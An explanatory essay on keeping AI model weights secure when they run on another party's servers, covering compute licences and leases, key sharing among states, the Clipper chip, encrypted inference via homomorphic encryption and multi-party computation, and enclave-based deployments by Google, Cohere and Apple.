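A licence that expires after a set amount of work doesn't need a clock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for AI chips that act as temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until it gets a new licence. A licence for the model in B might cover ten million tokens. If that is a day's work at full load, the operator can make it last ten days by running at a tenth of the load, but can't get more than ten million tokens. That should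 satisfy a key holder who fears large-scale misuse, but it is less useful to one who wants the model off by a particular date.

Delivering the licence is an easier problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a licence can travel by any channel, so it can reach machines with no internet connection. A courier could bring it on a memory stick.

How long the lease should last depends on whom the parties trust less. With a one-day lease, a refusal to renew takes effect within 24 hours, and after 12 on average. If researchers find a security flaw in the approved program, the key holder can stop renewing its lease, and the flawed version will stop running within a day. But the service in B then depends on the key holder every day, and a fault in A that lasts longer than the time left on the lease will stop every server.

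With a one-year lease, the operator can promise its customers a year's service and has time to move them to another model if the company in A turns hostile. But the company's refusal to renew takes up to twelve months to have any effect, and six on average. During that time, a dishonest operator could keep exploiting a known security hole while the weights remain in its servers' memory.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) take a middle position in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They consider a security processor, sealed into each AI chip, that enforces rules agreed between states. Each version of the rules expires after a set period, which might be one month at first, so that the states can fix early bugs quickly, and three months later on. If no new version arrives in time, the chip locks itself. Every approving state has to sign each new version, so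 any one of them could shut down everybody's chips by refusing. Worse, a state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable only its rivals' chips.

Their remedy is to let a smaller group extend the old version. But if one signature is enough for an extension, a state can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the looser ones for some of its data centres. If an extension needs more than half of the signatures and there are only three blocs, two can refuse to sign until the third meets their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest several partial fixes, such as having chips attest which version they run, but admit that an owner could claim some chips were lost in transit. They also record the opposite view, that the power to hold up the system might help states that want a larger share of the benefits or more caution.

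### Keeping the key cold

The offline key service that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for risky models gives an intruder very little time to reach the key, but it doesn't work well with short leases. If the same service also renewed a one-day lease, it would have to come online every day, and in a 3-of-5 scheme three shareholders would have to take part each time.

One solution is to use separate keys for launches and renewals. The decryption key stays offline, divided among shareholders who combine their shares only for a launch. A second key stays online and signs lease renewals. A thief who stole the renewal key could extend existing leases but couldn't decrypt the weights.

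### Locking the developer out

Dividing the key among five parties restricts only the copy in B. The company in A still has the original and can run it on its own. If no single party should be able to run the model at all, the developer must not have a readable copy either, from the start of training onward.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to arrange this. The developer can train the model on heavily protected servers, encrypt the finished weights and destroy the readable ones. Outsiders then have to trust that no other copy survived, because the developer cannot prove it. Alternatively, the developer can train inside an enclave, so that readable weights never leave it.

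Training in an enclave gives outsiders something to verify, but it reduces performance and complicates the developer's work. Asad and Grunseid measured a 13 per cent loss in training on a single server, whereas a leading model trains on thousands of servers connected by slower encrypted links. The developer's engineers also constantly inspect the model to find faults and test for dangerous abilities, and each of these tasks would need a program that the holders of the key shares had approved.

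The developer would also keep its data, code and experience, and could train a replacement. Martic, Leike and colleagues studied a related question in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), for a different technique in which each party holds part of the model itself. They measured how much training it takes to restore the missing part, and concluded that the technique might be feasible where training is very expensive.

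### The Clipper chip

Governments have tried key escrow before. In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while still allowing wiretaps. Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T, the only company that made a full product with the system, gives a first-hand account in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

Each chip had its own unit key, which the government split between two escrow agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number (32 bits), the key for that call encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). Investigators who recorded the call would take the serial number to both agencies, combine the two shares into the unit key and use it to decrypt the key for the call. This was a 2-of-2 scheme, so either agency could block a release. But the unit key was the same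 for every call, so once both agencies had released their shares, investigators could decrypt any call the chip had made or would make.

The flaw that made Clipper notorious was in how the chip checked the field, not in the agencies. To stop people from leaving out the field, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid one. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. Blaze, experimenting on a card that the National Security Agency had given him, found that about that many attempts produced a field that passed the check but gave investigators no access, so a user could still use the strong cipher. He wrote up the result in April 1994, and *The New York Times* reported it soon afterwards. By 1998 the government had abandoned Clipper.

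Cryptographers found weaknesses in other escrow systems too. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, attacked Clipper and several rival designs, including a software escrow scheme. A British protocol from a few years later had serious problems replacing stolen keys and handling changes in an organisation's structure, which is awkward for any treaty that members may join and leave. In 2015, when American and British officials were asking for a way into encrypted phones and messages, fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze, argued that a store of decryption keys would attract the most capable attackers and that the extra systems would create new flaws.

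Some of the objections to Clipper don't apply to model weights. Critics asked why criminals would use a cipher that the government could open when they were free to pick another. The operator in B can run a different model, but it can't choose another cipher for this one, because the company sends only encrypted weights. The parties to a shared model key would also join by agreement, and they would guard the key to one model, whereas Clipper's agencies would have guarded a key for every telephone. The objection to secrecy does apply. The government kept Clipper's cipher and much of its design classified, so outsiders had to find the checksum flaw by experiment. States that divide a key would want to publish every part of the system except the shares.

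### Sharing a key among states

A small trial has put one use of a model under joint control. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic put a model and a set of biology questions into one enclave, so that the institute couldn't read the weights and Anthropic couldn't read the questions. The test took under two hours. Neither side risked a secret, because the model was the small, old GPT-2 and the questions were public. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term shared model governance for arrangements in which nobody can train or run a model unless all the parties agree.

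Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes dividing the key among states. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine founding members would build it together: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the key to the weights, and two-thirds of the members would have to cooperate to decrypt them. The aim is to keep the United States, which would host half of the computing power, from seizing the finished model. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same note that includes its footnotes, suggests using Shamir's scheme or something similar to divide the key.

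If each of the nine founders has one share and two-thirds must agree, six can open the model and four can block it. The five English-speaking members, which already share intelligence, would need one more member to open it. The other four, which Forethought chose for their place in the chip supply chain, could block it by themselves.

The shares don't match the votes, however. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founders, so nothing major could pass without it. Yet six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without the United States. Aarne and Petrie argue that a major state would rarely accept such a position, because the others could combine to force it to share its technology or to slow the chips it relies on. They expect such states to insist on a veto. (They give the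 number of votes that can block as n − k, with k for the threshold, which is one too few: in a 3-of-5 scheme, two refusals leave three willing parties.)

Unequal shares would solve this. In Shamir's example, a company president holds three shares, a vice-president two and an ordinary executive one. If the United States held four shares, the other eight founders one each, and the threshold were nine, then the United States and any five others could open the model. The other eight together would be one share short, and any four of them could still block it. This keeps Forethought's two-thirds rule and adds the American veto, but it doesn't address the fear that the United States would seize the machines.

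For that purpose, the timing of a takeover matters more than the number of key shares required. While a project is training or serving a model, its weights are decrypted on thousands of chips at once, half of them in the United States. A government that took over the buildings then would find the model already running, and the other founders' shares would matter only at the next launch. Until then, their protection would depend on short leases and on how well the enclaves withstood a state that owned the hardware. Forethought's note calls for the encryption only if it is technically feasible, and doesn't address leases.

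Forethought does propose a quicker remedy, which is to give the leader of each founding state a kill switch for the data centres. Any one state could then stop the model, though starting it takes six. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept this, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the GPUs and can destroy only its own. It presents the whole plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The note's author has since become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

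Other plans for joint projects don't use divided keys. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an allied project led by the United States whose members could use the model through an online service or have it transferred to a licensed organisation on their own territory. A transfer would give each member far more independence than a key share, and the others couldn't reverse it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of middle powers, partly so that the United States and China can't cut them off. It lets the founders decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it.

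All of these plans, with or without shares, depend on keeping the weights safe from the most capable states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this level of security could take many years to reach, and that other parties would have to be able to verify it, including the security against insiders. For a similar reason, Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to use as few foreign-owned servers as possible, though they say better hardware security might one day make it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access.

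## Can encryption alone do the job, without trusting a chip?

Enclaves and divided keys both eventually put readable weights on a chip, so the company in country A has to trust the chip's maker. Two cryptographic methods avoid this. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Its secrecy rests on mathematics and requires no trust in the server's hardware or software (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Cerium*). Secure multi-party computation splits every number among several computers, none of which can read it alone.

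### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

RSA, an asymmetric cipher from the 1970s, shows the idea with small numbers. Its public key is two numbers, n and e. To encrypt a message, the sender raises it to the power e and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. With n = 33 and e = 3, the number 2 encrypts to 8, and the number 4 encrypts to 31, the remainder when 64 is divided by 33.

Suppose a server receives only the 8 and the 31. It multiplies them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The encryption of 8 is also 17, because 8 cubed is 512, which leaves a remainder of 17. So the server has multiplied 2 by 4 and got an encrypted 8 without learning any of the three numbers.

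This toy example is insecure because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Anyone can also encrypt every number from 0 to 32 with the public key and see which one gives 17. A much larger n fixes the first problem, but the second remains whenever an attacker can guess the likely messages.

It also doesn't work for addition. The encrypted 2 and 4 sum to 39, which leaves a remainder of 6, but the encryption of 6 is 18. A neural network needs both addition and multiplication, many times in a row. An encryption scheme that allows this is called fully homomorphic.

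### Noise, refreshing and the awkward functions

Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. CKKS hides a message under random-looking numbers that only the private key can remove. It also adds a small deliberate error, which its security depends on, so decryption gives an approximate answer. Multiplication can enlarge the error. If 3 decrypts as 3.001 and 4 as 4.001, their product decrypts as about 12.007. A neural network can tolerate small errors, but the server has to keep them from growing.

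Each multiplication also uses up part of the ciphertext (the encrypted data). Multiplying two numbers with four decimal places gives one with eight, so the server rounds back to four to keep the numbers from getting longer. Each rounding shrinks the range of values the ciphertext can hold. After a fixed number of multiplications in a row, the ciphertext has no room for another. That number is 13 in the set-up used in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026).

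The server then has to refresh the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping. In effect, it runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the private key, and gets a new ciphertext of the same value with room for more multiplications. Kanpak and Unat measured one refresh at 368 milliseconds on one NVIDIA H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 5,890 refreshes to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters.

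The matrix products that multiply a model's inputs by its weights are relatively easy to compute under encryption. They use only multiplication and addition, and one ciphertext packs thousands of numbers that the server can process together. Attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, is harder because it multiplies two sets of numbers that both come from the prompt and are therefore both encrypted.

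The remaining functions are even harder. CKKS supports only addition, multiplication and a rotation that shifts the positions of the packed numbers. A language model also needs division, exponentials and square roots to rescale its numbers and to turn attention scores into proportions (a function called softmax), so the server has to approximate each of these operations with additions and multiplications.

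For example, to find 1/x without dividing, a server can start with a guess y and repeatedly replace it with y × (2 − x × y). For x = 4 and a first guess of 0.1, this gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, close to the true 0.25. Each round takes two multiplications in a row, so four rounds use about eight of the 13 multiplications available before a refresh. A poorer first guess takes more rounds, and the server can't choose a good one because it can't see x.

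The same difficulty affects other approximations. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the wider the range of possible inputs, the longer the formula has to be for the same accuracy. A few unusually large numbers inside the model therefore slow the calculation for all the others. Developers reduce them by putting a fixed token in front of the prompt, or by mixing the numbers so that no single position holds a very large one.

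Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that such functions took more than 70 per cent of the time needed to produce each token. They moved the division in softmax to a second encryption scheme that can look up the answer in an encrypted table, and cut the time for one softmax from 44.1 seconds to 22.2.

### Whose secret the encryption keeps

The company in A wants to hide its weights from the operator in B. Nearly all of this research hides the user's prompt instead. In Jayashankar and colleagues' design, the user encrypts a question, the server processes it with weights it can read, and the user decrypts the answer. Fan and colleagues state that they don't protect the server's weights. *FHEON* (2025), a software framework for encrypted neural networks, describes readable weights on the server as typical. It could be extended to encrypted weights, but its developers did not pursue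 this.

Some papers describe their methods as protecting the model too, but the weights can still be readable on the server. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights secret from the user, but its server holds the whole model in plaintext. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster method that puts the prompt in an enclave and sends only masked numbers to an ordinary GPU, but that GPU also holds readable weights.

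This is sensible when the model's owner also owns the server. *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, a post by Zama, which sells homomorphic encryption, advises firms to host their models on servers they trust. In the running example, though, the operator in B owns the server. The operator would have the whole terabyte in readable form, and only the bank's questions would be secret.

If one party is to hold the servers while another controls the model, the weights must be encrypted. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists this as one of two common arrangements, suited to a model owner who won't share the model with the server. It treats the choice between them as affecting only speed, but encrypting the weights makes computation much slower.

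If only the prompt is encrypted, the server can read the weights, so in every layer it multiplies encrypted numbers by readable ones. If the weights are encrypted, the server can do this only for the first multiplication, and only if the prompt is readable. The result is encrypted, so the next layer has to multiply it by weights that are also encrypted.

Multiplying two encrypted numbers costs much more. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of long polynomials, c₀ and c₁, which the private key s opens as c₀ + c₁s. Multiplying it by a readable weight takes two products. Multiplying it by a second ciphertext gives

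(c₀ + c₁s)(d₀ + d₁s) = c₀d₀ + (c₀d₁ + c₁d₀)s + c₁d₁s²

which takes four products and leaves three parts instead of two. The server then has to fold the third part back into a pair with a further procedure. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that this procedure and the rounding often account for most of the cost.

Cornami, which makes accelerators for encrypted computing, advertises a fast method for multiplying readable matrices by encrypted ones. It says these products affect over 90 per cent of a language model's computation. The company in A could not use this method if it encrypted its weights.

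The weights also need far more storage. Jayashankar and colleagues report that the weights of Llama-3-8B take up 112 terabytes once encoded for CKKS. They compressed them to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repetition in the encoded numbers. Ciphertexts have to look random, so encrypted weights would have no repetition to exploit and would take at least 112 terabytes in the same layout. At that ratio, a model with one trillion parameters would need about 14 petabytes, compared with the company's original one terabyte.

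Encrypting only a small part of the model would take less computation. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024), the server holds a readable base model and trains an encrypted adapter for it from a customer's encrypted data. The company in A could similarly take an open model and encrypt only its own adapter. The operator could then steal only the encrypted adapter, but the company would have to give up using its better, private model.

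### A veto over every answer

If the company encrypts all its weights with its own public key and sends them to B, the operator can run the model but gets an encrypted answer. The key that decrypts the answer also decrypts the weights, so the company can't give it to the operator or the bank. Each encrypted answer has to go to A, where the company decrypts it and sends back the text.

The company can therefore veto every answer. By refusing to decrypt the next one, it can cut the operator off faster than any lease would. The operator can't prolong its access by slowing a clock, and none of its servers holds the key. The operator can keep computing, but it can't decrypt the results. The company could also share the veto by dividing the private key among several parties, so that each performs part of the decryption and none ever holds the whole key.

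The operator can provide answers in B only while the company is online, so a one-day fault in A would leave B without service for a day. The company also can't guarantee a period of use, as a long lease does, because anything that let customers decrypt answers without the company would also let them decrypt the weights.

Many systems would need the key holder's help more than once per answer. A language model has to feed each new token back into itself, and Kanpak and Unat report that the closest existing systems cannot do this on the server. The key holder has to decrypt the model's scores, choose the next token, encrypt it and send it back. With GPT-2 small, an old and small model, the key holder would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to produce 16 tokens.

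Kanpak and Unat's own system runs the whole text-generation loop on the server. It chooses each token under encryption, processing every entry in the vocabulary so that the server can't tell which one was chosen. The key holder decrypts only the finished text. Leaving the choice of tokens to the key holder would have saved only 2.2 per cent of the server's time per token.

If the company decrypts answers instead of letting users decrypt their own, the operator could send it a piece of the encrypted weight file and call it an answer. If the company returned whatever it decrypted, the operator could recover the model piece by piece. The company should therefore return only the chosen token. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each reply then reveals at most 17 bits, so leaking a terabyte of weights would take some 470 billion replies. That would take about 129 years at ten million tokens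 a day, but a busy service producing ten billion a day could leak the weights in 47 days if nobody noticed that the answers were nonsense.

To check for nonsense, the company has to read the answers, and the bank in B may not want a foreign company to do that. The bank could add a secret random number to the encrypted answer, let the company decrypt the sum, and then subtract the number. But then the company couldn't check what it was decrypting. A proof that the ciphertext came from the approved computation would solve this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes such cryptographic proofs. Checking one usually takes much less computation than repeating the original work, but producing one would add to the operator's already heavy workload.

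A known attack also recovers the private key of approximate schemes such as CKKS from decrypted results. Kanpak and Unat avoid it because their user never returns anything decrypted to the server. In B, the answers are meant to come back, so the company would have to add extra random noise to each result before releasing it.

Homomorphic encryption does less than an enclave to stop the operator from changing the model. The RSA server above changed an encrypted 2 into an encrypted 8 without being able to read it. An operator could likewise alter encrypted weights or add its own adapter, because anyone can encrypt with a public key. Jayashankar and colleagues say that homomorphic encryption doesn't by itself guarantee that the server performed the right computation. An enclave's measurement would show a change in the program before the key was released.

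### Splitting the weights between servers

In secure multi-party computation, the company could split a weight of 7 into 3 and 4, then send 3 to the operator in country B and 4 to another operator in country C. In practice it would choose the first share at random and do the arithmetic modulo a large number, as in Shamir's scheme.

Addition takes almost no work. To add a second weight of 6, held as 2 and 4, each operator adds its own shares, giving 5 and 8, which sum to 13. Multiplying by a number both operators can see is just as easy. Each multiplies its own share, so ten times the first weight is held as 30 in B and 40 in C.

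Multiplying two secrets requires communication. Suppose the model has to multiply the weight of 7, which B and C hold as 3 and 4, by an input of 5, which they hold as 1 and 4. The product is 3 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 4. B can compute 3 × 1 and C can compute 4 × 4, but each of the middle two terms combines shares held in different countries.

The standard solution uses three random numbers prepared in advance, the third being the product of the other two. Say they are 2, 3 and 6, which the operators also hold only as shares. The operators exchange just enough to reveal 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. These differences tell them nothing about the weight or the input, because the random numbers are secret and serve only once. The product they want is

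7 × 5 = (5 + 2) × (2 + 3) = 5 × 2 + 5 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 6

Both operators know the differences, 5 and 2. Every other term in the product is either a secret multiplied by a known number or the shared 6, so each operator can compute its part alone, and the two results sum to 35.

The operators can combine all the multiplications of one matrix product into a single exchange, but softmax and similar functions need many exchanges in sequence. If each layer needed ten and a round trip between B and C took 50 milliseconds, a 32-layer model such as Llama-3-8B would spend 16 seconds per token waiting for the network, however fast the chips were.

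Some designs therefore use both techniques. *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) describes protocols that use homomorphic encryption for matrix products and multi-party computation for the other functions. These designs are still slow. Jayashankar and colleagues cite one, BOLT, that took 91 seconds on a local network to run BERT-Base, a small language model, on 128 tokens. Their own purely homomorphic system took 8.8 seconds on eight GPUs. An earlier multi-party system, *PUMA* (2023), reported inference on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B in five minutes.

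The protection ends if the operators collude. They can add 3 and 4 to recover the weight and do the same for every other weight, and the company would have no way to detect it. A government with power over both could order them to do this, so the operators would have to be in countries that are unlikely to act together. The company could keep one set of shares itself, since it already knows the weights, but its servers would then have to take part in every multiplication of secret values. In either arrangement, each holder of a necessary share can stop the model at once by withdrawing.

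### Obfuscation

Program obfuscation would turn the model into a program that anyone could run but nobody could extract the weights from. The operator would enter a question and get a readable answer without needing a key holder to decrypt it. This would protect the weights, but the company would lose its veto because the operator could copy the program and run it anywhere. The company could restore the veto by making the program answer only questions the company had signed, and it would not have to see the answers.

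No such obfuscated program is available for a language model. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can obfuscate every program perfectly. They have since found weaker methods, but these are far too slow for programs of any useful size.

### How much slower

The fastest results of 2025 and 2026 are for either reading a prompt, whose tokens a system can process all together, or writing an answer. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first, and *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) measures both. In every row of the table, the server could read the weights.

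| System | Model | Job | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Read 128 encrypted tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Read 128 encrypted tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Read 128 encrypted tokens | Eight B200 | 43 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Read 128 encrypted tokens | One B200 | 241 s |
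| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Read 128 encrypted tokens | One H100 | 366 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Write one token | Eight RTX 4090 | 33 s |
| Yu, Ding and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Write one token | One A100 | 311 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Write one token, chosen under encryption | One H100 | 544 s |

A rival system, Sylph, read the same prompt slightly faster, in 20 seconds, according to You and colleagues. Yu, Soto and colleagues reported generating text with Llama-3-8B in less than 100 seconds per token on a GPU. Yu, Ding and colleagues rebuilt that system within their own software and measured about 490 seconds on an A100, so results from different teams are hard to compare.

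At 33 seconds per token, a 200-token reply would take an hour and 50 minutes. Park and colleagues also encrypted only part of the input, the last 128 of up to 4,096 tokens, assuming the rest was harmless background.

Jayashankar and colleagues also measured unencrypted inference on the same task. One B200 read the prompt in 0.02 seconds, so their encrypted version was about 12,000 times slower on the same chip. An H100 took 0.03 seconds without encryption, which makes the later result of You and colleagues on that chip about 3,000 times slower. At that ratio, a service that needs 1,000 GPUs would need three million to hide its users' prompts. Using enclaves instead would add between a few dozen and several hundred GPUs. Encrypting the weights as well would make inference even slower, but none of these teams measured by how much.

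The software is improving quickly. A system published in 2025 took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100, and a year later You and colleagues ran it in 24.6 seconds on the same kind of chip. Another improvement of that size would still leave Llama-3-8B more than 100 times slower than normal. Jayashankar and colleagues estimate that the best proposed design for a special chip would be only 4.4 times as fast as eight B200s.

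Jayashankar and colleagues suggest medical risk prediction and legal document search as uses where a wait of tens of seconds matters little. But a user in B who can wait that long could also wait for an answer from a server in A. And if the company has to decrypt every answer anyway, it could run the model at home on one ordinary GPU instead of helping thousands in B.

The models in these tests are also more than 100 times smaller than the company's. Very large models usually use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and which ones depends on the text. Xiaomi's model uses 42 billion of its 1.02 trillion weights. To keep the selection secret, the server would have to compute with all the weights and discard most of the results under encryption. For Xiaomi's model, that is 24 times as much arithmetic, before counting the computation added by encryption.

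## Who already deploys models this way, and who holds the keys?

Encrypted inference is still far too slow for an ordinary commercial service, so the companies that already run valuable models on other people's machines rely on enclaves, though to protect different secrets. Google uses them to put its Gemini models in customers' buildings without letting the customers read the weights, which is close to the arrangement between the company in A and the operator in B. Cohere and Apple use them to hide users' questions from the company that runs the model. Anthropic and OpenAI rent servers, so they have to consider the risk from the companies that own those servers.

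### Gemini on the customer's hardware

Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's cloud services outside Google's data centres. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. The air-gapped version has no outside connection and runs on hardware Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, and Google manages the software.

Google has published more about the connected version. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the server, while Google supplies and manages the software. The server must be a Dell machine with two Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, matching Google's parts list exactly. A Google technician installs the software on site, and the customer's staff then send their questions over the local network.

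Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* presents the protected virtual machines and their attestation as a way to "protect model weights and prompt data in use". Dell advertises that models and data stay encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". That covers the transfer, but not the GPU's own memory, where the weights are still unencrypted.

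The customer has to keep the machine online. Google Cloud's *how it works* describes a heartbeat that maintains the attestation between the machine and Google. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the protected virtual machines shut down and stay down until it resumes. This works like a lease with a 30-minute term, though Google doesn't call it one.

Google can therefore remotely stop Gemini in a customer's building in about 30 minutes. As with any lease, a customer that blocks the connection only switches off its own copy, and a broken cable that takes an hour to repair would also switch it off. The company in A would have trouble selling those terms to a bank in B that needed the model for its daily business.

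Google almost certainly issues the key that decrypts the weights, although its guides don't specify the issuer. Google writes the software, runs the attestation service and delivers the model. The firewall rules in Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* open the same route for attestation and model downloads.

The strength of the cut-off depends on this missing detail. If a restarted machine has to fetch the key from Google, a customer who disables the shutdown keeps the model only until the next restart. If the key stays on the machine, the cut-off depends entirely on the software enforcing the shutdown. Google also doesn't say which clock counts the 30 minutes. The machine gets the time from Google's time servers over the customer's network, which may leave it open to clock tampering, a risk for any lease.

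The arrangement depends on Intel as well. The customer must open an account with Intel's certification service, give Google the account's access keys and let the machine reach Intel's attestation service. (These keys identify the customer to Intel. They don't decrypt the weights.)

The customer's access to its own copy can lapse too. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) describe a problem in the first public preview, in September 2025. An account key more than 14 days old could no longer generate the credentials needed to query the model, so the customer had to create a new one. Google listed this as a known issue, so it was probably not meant as a control.

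Customers' data has weaker protection from Google than Google's model has from customers. Google promises that customers keep all their data on their premises, but it also writes and manages the program that reads the data. The firewall list includes a "recitation check service" run by Google. Google uses "recitation" for answers that repeat existing text at length, so the machine apparently sends Google something about its answers, perhaps only a fingerprint. To know exactly what leaves the building, a customer would have to inspect the program.

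So far this is a trial. As of July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API*, customers could use the product only for evaluation and testing, in the United States and fourteen allied countries. The technical guide lists only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sambi announced previews of newer Flash models in April, but Google has not yet relied on the half-hour lease to protect its most valuable weights.

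### Gemini with no line to Google

The air-gapped version can't have a heartbeat, since Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* says that it needs no connection to Google Cloud. It is still the more mature product. Google had approval to run it for secret US government work by April 2025, according to Shirodkar (2025) in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*. SC Media names three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early users of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reported in October that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available on the air-gapped version. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform supports confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs.

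Google doesn't explain in its public descriptions how such a machine gets its key after a restart. The key could stay on site, either in a security chip that releases it only to the approved software or on a separate key server in the same building. The machine could then restart by itself, and Google couldn't stop it unless the software contains an expiry date, which no Google guide mentions. Google could still withhold new versions. Alternatively, a courier could bring the key for each restart. Google could then refuse a restart, but the customer would have no model until the courier arrived.

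Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced its own offer in April 2026 to install Gemini on a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, in its own data centres or on the customer's premises. The server can be fully disconnected from outside networks. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model is held only in volatile memory, so "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone." He also said that tampering with the confidential mode switches the machine off and leaves a marker in it, and that the machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

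Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) repeats the claim about memory and adds Cirrascale's conclusion that nobody can steal the model. Both articles rely on the seller's account. Cirrascale's product page mentions neither keys nor confidential computing.

A server that loses its only copy of the model in a power cut needs a new copy when the power returns. Driggers told VentureBeat that loading a new version requires a connection to Google, which can be private. For customers who never allow a connection, Cirrascale replaces the whole server. If a power cut requires the same procedure, the customer has no model until Google or Cirrascale restores it.

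If the machine can restart by itself, an encrypted copy of the model must be on a disk on site, and the machine must have some way to get the key. "Only in memory" would then describe just the unencrypted weights. Google's connected server has six drives, totaling about 92 terabytes, for the data of the virtual machines that run Gemini, so at least that version probably keeps an encrypted copy on disk.

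The model is harder to copy if the machine loses it at power-off, but this doesn't give Google a way to shut the model off, because the custodian controls the power. If Google and the customer fell out, a disconnected machine would keep answering questions as long as it had steady power.

It is also unclear who owns the machine. Driggers says Cirrascale or its customer owns the hardware, which fits Google's connected version, but that version needs a constant connection. The air-gapped version needs no connection, but Sambi wrote in the same week that it runs on hardware from Google. Cirrascale may have an arrangement that Google's guides don't cover.

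Google plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated in Europe, which local partners run in Google's place, according to the Taiwanese news report *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026). The local operator can keep the system running for up to 12 months without contact with Google and can block Google's updates. Customers or the local partner can also keep the root key for their data outside Google's infrastructure.

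That key protects the customers' data, and Google mentions no similar arrangement for Gemini's weights. If the 12 months also apply to Gemini, a European operator would have a year to move its customers to another model, compared with half an hour on the connected version. Google has not set a launch date.

### Hiding the question instead of the model

Cohere built its encrypted Model Vault for customers who want nobody else to read their prompts. Cohere's *Security Model* lists both Cohere and the cloud provider that owns the servers among the parties the customer doesn't have to trust. Requests travel encrypted, and the keys to decrypt them exist only inside the enclave, as with the bank in B. An Intel service confirms the attestation.

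Cohere still decides which model runs, who may use it and when to withdraw it. The customer can refuse to send a request if the attestation shows that the software has changed, but can't keep the old version running. Cohere lists the virtual machine's image and the program images inside it as trusted components, but not the weights. Unless one of those images contains the weights, the customer has to trust Cohere that the model hasn't changed.

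Cohere acknowledges that the cloud provider can still stop or restart the service, and outsiders may see the timing and size of requests and which model they go to. The enclave should also hide Cohere's weights from the provider while the model runs. But Cohere sells the product as protection for prompts and doesn't describe how the weights reach the enclave or who holds the key that decrypts them.

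Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, offers similar privacy to people who use its phones and computers. When a request is too demanding for the device's own model, the device encrypts it and sends it to servers that Apple built around its own chips. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and the device sends data only to servers that can prove they run published software. Apple says the servers delete each request after answering it and that its administrators can't read the requests.

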